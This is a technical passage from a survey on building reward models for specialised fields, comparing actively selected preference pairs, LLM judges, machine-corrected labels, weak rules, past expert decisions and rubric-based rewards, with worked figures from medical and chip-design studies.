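The best average policy score, in the last row of the table, came from pairs ranked without any judgement, on the assumption that a large model writes better answers than a tiny one. This method has a limit in specialised fields. Such pairs can teach a medical policy to avoid a weak model's blunders, but not the errors that the strong model also makes, which are the ones for which a project most needs experts.

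Other evidence is less favourable to active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. On general helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following, the rule gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs from collapsing, mainly with the weakest model. The study tested only this rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The extra computing time would matter less to a hospital, where expert time is scarcer.

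Cercola and colleagues tested their method with amounts of data closer to those of a specialised project. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the best version raised a small reward model's accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7%. With 3,500, it reached 63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs, but that comparison rests on a single run, and the random baseline had become worse with more data. They also note that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worsened performance on some tasks in 2017 work by Christiano's team.

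### What instance-dependent selection guarantees

Some theoretical work gives firmer assurances. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed pool of pairs and aim to predict the winner of every one. Their simpler rule calculates a confidence interval for the difference in reward within each pair. If the estimate for one pair is 3 ± 2, the whole interval lies above zero and the winner is settled. If the estimate for another is 0.2 ± 0.5, the sign is still in doubt. A rule that looks for the widest interval would ask about the settled pair, whereas Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest value of

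half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|

This is −1 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the doubtful one. In the paper's example, d unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except one with a small difference ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing uncertainty evenly takes d/ε² labels, while the paper's rule takes d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200.

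A more elaborate algorithm has a general guarantee that, with a probability the user sets in advance, it correctly predicts the winner of every pair in the pool. The number of labels it needs depends on how close the actual pairs are, whereas existing guarantees covered only the worst case. However, the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that no pair is exactly tied, and that raters can judge the same pair repeatedly with independent errors. An expert who sees a pair again may remember their earlier judgement. The algorithm also repeats all the queries from its main rounds at the end, because the proof requires data whose selection didn't depend on earlier labels.

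Identifying every preferred answer correctly is a questionable goal when specialists are divided. If 52% of them prefer surgery to monitoring, the reward difference ε is about 0.08 and 1/ε² is about 156. The algorithm would spend much of its budget finding out which option has the slight majority, though this hardly matters to a patient.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on general chatbot data in batches of 50 labels. Its reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those from five alternatives, including random selection. They also did better at picking the best of eight answers, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. In the simulated test of the more elaborate algorithm, choosing only the pairs that were hardest to call did badly, because those pairs all resembled one another and the other pairs were neglected.

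### Correcting a language model's labels

A project can have a language model label every pair of answers and ask people to correct the most likely mistakes. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair and trained a reward model on its choices. They then sorted the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o. They kept the labels with strong agreement, automatically reversed those with the strongest disagreement, and had people label the next most doubtful pairs. The team trained a new reward model on these corrections, each counted four times, along with the labels they trusted, and repeated the process.

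The method needed human labels for about 9,700 pairs (6%) in HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and about 6,500 (7%) in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model's accuracy was 89.6% on the conversations, up from GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on the summaries, up from 78.8%. The team also used DPO to train policies on the corrected labels, and an LLM judge compared the policies' answers with the starting model's. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy.

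| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen corrections | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Xu and colleagues had altered the "human" labels, which came from the public datasets. They trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of them for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They argue that this removes more mistakes than it adds, and policies trained on the altered labels did score higher. But the altered labels are also easier for another reward model to reproduce, so the 6% and 7% figures are probably optimistic.

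The method works if the language model's mistakes look unusual. In a technical field, though, the model may make the same mistake confidently and consistently. Suppose that in most pairs its labels ignore the warfarin interaction and favour the friendlier answer. The reward model learns this pattern, so its predictions match the wrong labels and the method treats them as reliable. In the few pairs where the language model took the interaction into account, its correct labels look like errors, and the method may reverse them automatically.

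Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than ten checks in a project with 10,000 pairs. If 5% of the trusted labels shared one mistake, ten random checks would miss it about 60% of the time. Sixty checks would find at least one example about 95% of the time, so a hospital should probably use some of its expert labels on pairs that look easy.

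### Picking the best of several answers

An expert can also choose the best of N answers instead of the better of two. The developers then pair the winner with one of the rejected answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show why this makes each preference pair more useful. In a simplified version, where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw, the difference in learned reward between two answers is roughly

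N × log(F(better) / F(worse))

where F is the share of the policy's answers that are no better than the one in question. For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the difference is about 1.2 when N is 2 and 9.4 when N is 16. A larger difference can survive more estimation error before the ranking flips. But as N grows, nearly all the winners come from the top of the range, and the data contains few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

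They tested this on general prompts, with a reward model supplying the labels. With N at 16, 2,048 preference pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N at 2. Whether that saves expert time depends on how long it takes to find the best of 16. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, so finding 2,048 winners would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 needed with N at 2. The researchers say a tournament needs only about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

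Best-of-16 labelling is worthwhile only if an expert can pick the best of 16 answers in less than four times the time needed to compare two. A chemist glancing at drawings of molecules might manage that, but a lawyer comparing memos probably would not, because 16 memos are eight times as much reading as two.

The mix of candidate answers also affects the reward model's accuracy. On a safety dataset, adding more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues explain that answers of intermediate quality help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. A team worried about dangerous doses should therefore keep some mediocre answers among the candidates.

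### Selection with real experts

The pairs that a selection rule finds most informative are often the hardest to judge. If experts mislabel 10% of ordinary pairs and 30% of selected ones, then by the formula in the section on wrong labels, an ordinary label is worth 0.64 of a clean one and a selected label 0.16. A selected pair would have to be four times as informative as an ordinary one to be equally useful. Experts should be able to abstain, but the selection rule has to record abstentions, or it may keep choosing the same pair.

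Experts also work in batches. The DeepMind system updated its models after every 64 labels, and a group of physicians might need a week to produce that many. Frequent updates may not be essential, since Xu and colleagues saw no significant benefit from dividing the labels into finer batches and recommend about two batches. A large batch can be repetitive, because the 50 most uncertain pairs may all concern the same drug. Limiting each question to one pair helps only if the questions vary. Asghari and colleagues selected answers but left prompt selection to future work. For a hospital with thousands of possible questions and time for 500 labels, the choice of questions may matter more than the choice of answers.

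Actively selected data is also hard to reuse. The pairs reflect where one reward model was uncertain about one policy's answers, and a newer policy will make different mistakes. The pairs also over-represent difficult cases, so a project still needs some randomly chosen pairs to measure accuracy fairly. When specialists disagree, selection can change the reward. In the prostate cancer example, the ranking of surgery and monitoring could reverse if the selection rule drops comparisons with the incomplete answer C because everyone agrees it is worse than B.

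## Preference labels made without asking experts to compare

Even well-chosen comparisons can take experts hundreds of hours, so many projects get preference pairs in other ways. They can have a language model compare the answers, use a known correct answer or a deliberately inserted error to determine which answer is better, or treat a decision an expert has already made as preferred to the alternatives.

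### A language model as the rater

An LLM judge labels pairs as a person would, by picking one of two answers. The order of the answers can affect its choice, so careful developers randomise the order. Judges also tend to favour their own writing and text that resembles it, according to the research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). The paper also cites agreement of over 80% between strong judges and people on general chat, but warns that a judge's verdicts can be highly repeatable yet match human ratings poorly.

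Specialists have agreed with LLM judges less often. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two models' answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, whereas the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 percentage points in each field, or one question in 25.

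GPT-4, the judge, is now an old model, but the reasons it disagreed with the experts are still instructive. One dietitian objected to an answer that didn't warn about the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often overlooked harmful errors like this. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts preferred answers a client could easily follow. In a follow-up, lay people agreed with GPT-4 more than the experts did.

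A model that knows a field well may still be poor at judging experts' preferences in it. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which presents the ChemBench benchmark, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) asked language models which molecule they preferred in 1,000 of the pairs that the 35 Novartis chemists had compared. The models often matched the chemists' choices no better than guessing would, although the best of them beat every chemist in the ChemBench study on questions with known answers. Disagreement among the Novartis chemists limited how high a model could score, but the Novartis team's small model had done much better than chance. The language models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

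The most recent medical comparison still found large differences between AI judges and physicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare four AI systems' answers to questions in the physicians' own specialties, on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs. Ranking four systems on five criteria involves 30 head-to-head orderings. The reported correlations imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians on 22 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 on 19, GPT-5.5 on 12, and the three judges pooled on 14. Guessing would match 15 on average. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, although the physicians ranked it last on every criterion.

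The judges did generally agree with the physicians about the best system, and some of the other systems were nearly tied. The physicians also agreed only weakly with one another, with weighted kappas between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. The survey was run by the company behind OpenEvidence, the system the physicians rated highest. This is a bigger concern for the ranking than for the comparison between physicians and judges.

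Agreement between LLM judges and experts varies by field and task. In *Before the Action* (2026), one judge's ranking of 16 models had a correlation of 0.97 with experts' rankings in financial analysis but only 0.53 in biomedical science. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. A judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched individual experts' choices between research reports 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. That test had only ten pairs of reports, but it illustrates why a judge's agreement with experts should be reported alongside the experts' agreement with each other.

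### When agreement on style hides disagreement on substance

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 800 of them the better-written answer is also medically sounder. A judge that scores only the writing agrees with physicians on 80% of the pairs but mislabels the other 200, which are the ones that could teach a reward model to put soundness ahead of polish. Training on the judge's labels then produces a policy that writes well every time. When both answers in a pair are equally polished, the judge has little basis for choosing between them.

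Physicians and judges in the study by Feng and colleagues agreed most on completeness, where both tended to favour longer answers. That agreement is little evidence that a judge can spot a wrong dose.

RM-Bench, a general benchmark, measures the problem by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 92% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, but only 54% when the incorrect answer did. A project can run a similar check by separately calculating how often a judge agrees with the experts on pairs where they chose the shorter or plainer answer.

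### GPT-4's labels for medical questions

*UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is a large public example of machine-labelled medical preferences. The team collected eight answers from different models to each of about 100,000 questions, and GPT-4 scored them. For DPO, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random lower-ranked answer as the rejected one. If several answers tied for first, they chose GPT-4's own, which builds a preference for GPT-4's style into the data. For the reward model, they used every pair with different scores, about 1.8 million pairs. The project, including writing questions and answers, cost about $20,000.

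Three biomedical experts checked 1,000 pairs set aside for testing. They kept 777 and overruled GPT-4 on 163 of these, or 21%. If such errors were random, each machine label would be worth about a third of an error-free one, which is still good value at this price.

The reward model agreed with the corrected labels on 80.5% of the test pairs, compared with 75% to 78% for four general reward models. On the 163 pairs where the experts had overruled GPT-4, it agreed with the experts 77% of the time, even though its medical training labels came from GPT-4. If GPT-4's mistakes had followed a consistent rule, the reward model would probably have learned the rule and repeated them. Many of the errors were therefore plausibly random enough to average out.

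DPO on a mixture of medical and general pairs modestly raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on medical exam questions, from 75.9% to 77.3%. The questions are multiple-choice, so the scores don't show whether the model's advice to patients improved.

### Many judgements from each expert label

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses a language model to expand a small set of labelled pairs. The model first learns to write out its reasoning. It then judges each pair several times without seeing the label, using different prompts and random seeds. Each judgement contains an explanation and a choice, and the label shows whether the choice is right.

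The method grades each judgement by its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model found its own words:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one half. Lower perplexity gives a higher confidence score. A correct judgement counts as +2 if its score is above a threshold and +1 if it is below, and an incorrect one counts as −2 or −1 in the same way. Every correct judgement then forms a pair with every incorrect one, so two correct and three incorrect judgements yield six pairs. The model trains on these with DPO, and each pair's loss has the weight

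w = log(1 + exp(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|))

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the two grades and α is a setting. With α at 1, a confident correct judgement paired with a confident mistake gets a weight of 4.0, and two hesitant judgements get 2.1.

The new pairs contain different judgements of the same answers, so they add no questions and no expert knowledge. If the judgements of a pair of answers are all correct or all wrong, that pair produces no new pairs. Like JudgePanel's filter, this step therefore wastes the expert's labels on questions that the model always gets wrong. Sampling more judgements helps only if the model sometimes gets the question right.

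The specialised test used 3,500 pairs based on iCliniq, an online medical consultation service, with 3,000 for training and 500 for testing. The judge started from Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Accuracy on the medical pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B as a judge, untrained | 51% |
| Scalar reward model, same 3,000 pairs | 68% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet as a judge | 80% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 81% |
| GFRIEND | 83% |

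The gain over the scalar model is large, but the lead over GPT-4o is within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 84% to 66% without the graded weights. That drop is surprisingly large, because with these grades the largest weight is always less than twice the smallest, whatever α is. The result needs repeating on other specialised data before a hospital relies on it.

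### People check, models multiply

For Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward models tested on Chinese law earlier, people and language models split the labelling on a larger scale. People labelled a "gold" set of general preference pairs, using search engines and other tools to check facts. Language models labelled a much larger "silver" set, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

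The second stage was fully automated. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone, then used it, LLM judges and the best model from the first stage to filter tens of millions of public pairs down to about 26 million.

In the first round, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering without those examples. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement.

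Human labels also helped more when annotators had more guidance and better tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had guidance on what to look for in each pair, and to 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other tools as well. This supports collecting fewer, better-researched labels as examples and checks when expert time is scarce, and having models label the rest.

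The gold set still does not cover new fields. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 86% on seven general benchmarks but scored 71% on the Chinese legal pairs. A law firm could copy the procedure, but it would need lawyers to label its own gold set.

### Known answers, planted errors and simple rules

If a question already has a good reference answer, a program or language model can score new answers against it and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The 39,000 legal pairs were made this way. The judge then relies less on its own knowledge. The typical error is to penalise a sound answer because it differs from the reference, such as one that recommends another acceptable antibiotic. If the reference is outdated, every answer that follows newer guidance is labelled wrongly.

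Developers can also create the worse answer themselves. For example, they can take a correct answer about methotrexate, change "once a week" to "once a day", and label the original as better. The label is almost certainly right, and the two answers have the same length and tone, so the reward model can't use those features to tell them apart. But the pairs cover only mistakes that somebody thought to insert, and real answers also contain less tidy errors, such as a correct dose for the wrong diagnosis. If a language model rewrites the whole answer, its style may also reveal which version was altered.

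Labels made with simple rules cost even less. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that favour features such as longer answers, more numbers or fewer offensive words. A statistical model estimated how reliable each rule was and combined the rules' votes into one label with a confidence value. On HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot conversations, the combined label matched the human choice only 53% of the time. By the formula for wrong labels, it would take about 280 of these labels to equal one clean label, even if the errors were random.

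Errors in preference labels made without expert comparisons often aren't random. For a question about when Nebraska joined the union, one answer gave the correct year, "1867", and the other was "What year?". The combined rules ranked the second answer higher.

Adding about 1,000 of the most confident rule-made labels to 1,448 human ones raised the reward model's score on HH-RLHF from 53.1 to 54.1, but the rules didn't help when the team started with at least 7,236 human labels. On a smaller dataset labelled mostly by graduate students, the score rose from 71.2 to 78.2 after the team added 16,500 rule-labelled pairs. The longer answer was the right choice 70% of the time in that dataset, so the reward model may have gained much of its accuracy by learning to favour longer answers.

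### Past decisions as preferences

Engineers, doctors and lawyers leave records of what they decided, and each decision implies that they preferred the option they chose to the ones they passed up. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, applied this idea to chip design. Their task was to position a chip's large components, such as memory blocks, so that there was room for the wiring and signals arrived on time. Experts find it hard to write down everything they consider, but finished layouts are available.

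The researchers took 50 expert-assisted layouts of one chip design from each of two collections. They treated each layout as a sequence of steps, each placing one component. At each step, they paired the expert's position with a random legal one and labelled the expert's as better. They then fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a second reward model on the experts' sequences of moves instead, by searching for a reward under which those moves would be good choices.

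The table shows how often each reward scored the expert's position higher than every one of several random alternatives. The wire-length column gives the results for a standard hand-written reward.

| Chip design | Guessing | Wire length | Learned from sequences | Learned from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (used in training) | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| superblue1 (used in training) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
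| ariane136 (new but similar) | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| superblue18 (new and different) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The reward model trained on pairs was almost perfect on familiar designs but no better than guessing on an unfamiliar one. Random positions are usually poor, so a reward model can reject them with rules that hold for only one chip. Harder alternatives, such as positions an expert considered and rejected, would probably be more useful for training, but the finished layout doesn't show them.

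Even so, both learned rewards produced better layouts on average than the wire-length reward. On seven unfamiliar designs, the policy trained on sequences reduced the length of the final wiring by 9% and the one trained on pairs by 4%. On superblue18, where the pair-trained reward had scored no better than guessing, its layout had more congestion but shorter wiring and better timing than the layout from the sequence-trained reward. Matching the expert's exact position is evidently an imperfect test, since other positions can be just as good. The experts still did better than both policies, whose wiring on superblue1 was 12% and 22% longer than theirs.

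In other fields, a past decision may reflect circumstances that are missing from the record. A doctor may have prescribed the second-best drug because the patient couldn't afford the best one. Labelling that prescription as better than every alternative would train the reward model to prefer the second-best drug even for patients who can afford the best one.

### Why more machine labels can't remove a shared bias

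Suppose that specialists choose the answer with a drug warning in 90% of pairs where only one answer has it. An LLM judge chooses it in only 40%, because it likes the friendlier answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the warning should add log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to an answer's reward. With n machine labels, the project instead observes a share of 40%, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

The standard error of the share of labels favouring the warning is 4.9 percentage points with 100 labels, 0.5 with 10,000 and 0.05 with a million. Extra labels shrink this random error, but the share stays near 40%, 50 points below the specialists' 90%. The learned reward for the warning therefore settles at log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, and the reward model penalises warnings more consistently as labels are added.

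As with ensembles of reward models, adding judges doesn't help if they share the same preference. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges matched human labels 48% of the time, compared with 51% for one small judge trained on preferences. More varied panels can do better. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

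A project can detect this bias with a few expert labels. If it believes that its judge disagrees with specialists on 15% of pairs, it would expect three disagreements on 20 pairs about drug interactions. If the judge has the bias described above, and its choices are otherwise unrelated to the specialists', the expected number is about 12 (20 × 0.58). A project that investigates whenever it finds eight or more disagreements would catch the bias 97% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. The check would take ten hours at 30 minutes per pair, the time ProMedical's physicians needed.

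If the 20 pairs are drawn at random and drug interactions make up 5% of the data, only one pair on average will involve them. The bias raises the overall disagreement rate from 15% to about 17%, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 1,100 random checks. A project should therefore sample separately from each topic where a mistake would be dangerous, and also sample at random to catch problems nobody anticipated. The experts should choose before they see the judge's verdict, because a fluent explanation of the wrong choice may persuade them too.

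## Rubrics: scoring answers against a checklist

A rubric lists what a good answer to a question must contain and how much each item counts. A language model, called the grader, checks answers against the list. A preference label covers only one pair of answers, whereas a rubric applies to every answer to the question. When the policy changes during training, the grader can therefore score its new answers without taking up more expert time.

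### One answer scored by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula puts his full deficit at 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is risky. An answer's score is the weighted average introduced earlier, which is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

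Suppose answer A applies the formula and prescribes all 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but skips the calculation. The table uses the weights from the researchers' training runs.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
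| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Recognises severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.68. Unlike rewards learned from comparisons, these scores have a fixed zero point, so a clinic could set a minimum score, or refuse to send any answer that fails an essential criterion. But the rubric turns the reference answer's choices into rules. An answer that corrected half the deficit first, giving 390 mEq, would fail the dose criterion even if some physicians preferred that dose.

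Splitting the judgement into parts also makes the score steadier. If a grader misjudges 7% of criteria at random, a score based on one criterion has a random error of about 25 percentage points (one standard deviation). With twelve equally weighted criteria, the error falls to about 7 points. Mistakes that the grader makes consistently don't average out.

### HealthBench's criteria and negative points

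OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to evaluate medical answers, and researchers have since used its rubrics for training too. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 invented conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports 48,562 different criteria.

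*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries. About 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from a set of 34 that recur across conversations. About 70% described content an answer should include, and 30% described content it should avoid. The median summary had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, and an answer with that fault loses the points. The score is the answer's total divided by the sum of the positive points available. Suppose a conversation has 40 positive points and a criterion worth −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that earns 32 points but recommends that dose scores (32 − 8) / 40, or 60%. A safe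 answer that earns 20 points scores 50%, so the dangerous answer ranks higher. An answer that earns 5 points and recommends the dose scores −7.5%.

The standard grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion in a separate request. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters by collecting 20 models' answers to the 610 conversations about mental health and having three of those models each grade all the answers. The graders ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient gave scores about 12 percentage points higher than the strictest. GRPO subtracts each group's average, so uniform leniency would cancel out in training, but it would matter to a clinic that set its threshold with one grader and then switched to another.

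A good HealthBench score doesn't show that a model is safe in general. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on unscreened medical conversations and another on data selected for safety. They scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 19.9% and 19.8%. On a separate benchmark of risks to patients, 38% of the answers from the version trained on unscreened data were safe, compared with 75% from the other.

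### Turning rubrics into rewards

Few fields have thousands of expert-written rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for the medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Each model received a question and a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger language model, and listed the facts, reasoning steps and common mistakes that a grader should look for. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a grader without specialist knowledge could check it.

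The researchers then compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion separately and a program calculates the weighted average. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the answer along with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Explicit aggregation shows where an answer lost points. Implicit aggregation needs no numerical weights, but it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the grader.

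They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o mini as the grader. One baseline used the grader's rating of the answer, given without a rubric, as the reward. Another used the grader's rating of the answer against the reference answer. A third applied the same four general criteria to every question, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

Implicit aggregation worked best overall. It scored up to 31% higher than the plain rating on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because they left out requirements specific to each question. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading biases.

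Rubrics also made small graders more useful. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the reward, a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the score rose from 25.3% to 27.9%. Better small graders would help a hospital that has to run the grader on its own computers to protect patient data.

### Where the expert input matters

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench for training as well as testing, which allowed a comparison with physicians' rubrics. They trained on about 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

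| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Compared with the plain rating, adding a reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric alone by 8.1, and the two together by 12.0. The researchers describe even their weakest rubrics as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Judging by the margins of error that Flathers and colleagues report, a score on 1,000 conversations is uncertain by roughly 1.7 points either way, before including any variation between training runs. Both the 0.3-point difference and the 1.1-point lead of machine-written rubrics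 over the physicians' are therefore too small to treat as real.

The results suggest that experts can contribute as much by writing or approving one good answer per question as by writing the rubric. However, training the model to imitate the expert answers produced the lowest score in the table, while turning them into rubrics produced the highest.

Models that are better at writing rubrics have less need for reference answers. When neither model was given reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result with physicians' rubrics, while o3-mini's led to 32.4%. Both models are old, and current ones may do better where their medical knowledge is sound. But without a reference answer, any gap in a model's knowledge will affect its rubrics as well as its own answers.

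Experts may not need to spend long on the weights either. In another test, full rubrics scored 37.2% with importance labels and 38.8% without them, while rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. But these are average scores, and a rare, fatal dosing error would hardly change them. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting them often takes human intuition and expertise.

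### Testing machine-written criteria

Language models asked to write a rubric without examples produce criteria that only weakly resemble human ones, according to *RubricRAG* (2026). Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions made its criteria more like the human ones. A hospital with a few hundred good rubrics could use them as examples, much as the Skywork team did with similar human-labelled pairs.

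Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, instead test each criterion on sample answers. They collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and calculate

edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

A criterion's edge is the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do. If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The method drafts five rubrics, keeps the one with the highest average edge, and fills gaps with useful criteria from the other four. To check for omissions, it has a language model write an answer that meets every criterion, then has a reviewer model identify what is still wrong or missing. It then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could meet.

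On professional, clinical and general tasks, the resulting scores agreed 9% more closely with scores from expert-written rubrics than the best competing method's scores did. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on these rubrics scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on a competing method's rubrics.

Using the edge relies on the stronger model giving better answers, which is usually a reasonable assumption but limits what the test can find. If neither model ever mentions a particular drug interaction, a criterion about it has an edge of zero. The criterion survives the final pruning but lowers the average of any draft that includes it, so the method is less likely to choose that draft. Experts are most useful for this kind of criterion.

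### ProMedical's safety veto

HealthBench's negative points can be outweighed by thoroughness, as the dangerous-dose example showed. Geng and colleagues designed ProMedical to rule this out. Their rubrics have three groups of criteria, each with its own score:

- S1, proficiency, is the weighted share of accuracy, completeness and similar criteria that the answer meets. The weights sum to 1.
- S2, excellence, counts extra merits such as empathy.
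- S3, safety, counts violations such as serious fabrications or harmful advice.

To compare two answers, the method first prefers the one with fewer violations. If they tie, it prefers the higher S1, and if they tie again, the higher S2. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the policy's reward is

reward = clip(S1 + αS2, 0, 1 + β) − λS3, with λ ≥ 1 + β

The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β. The setting α determines the value of each extra merit, and β leaves room for a bonus when proficiency is perfect. Because λ is at least as large as the first part's maximum, one violation cancels all the points an answer gets from it.

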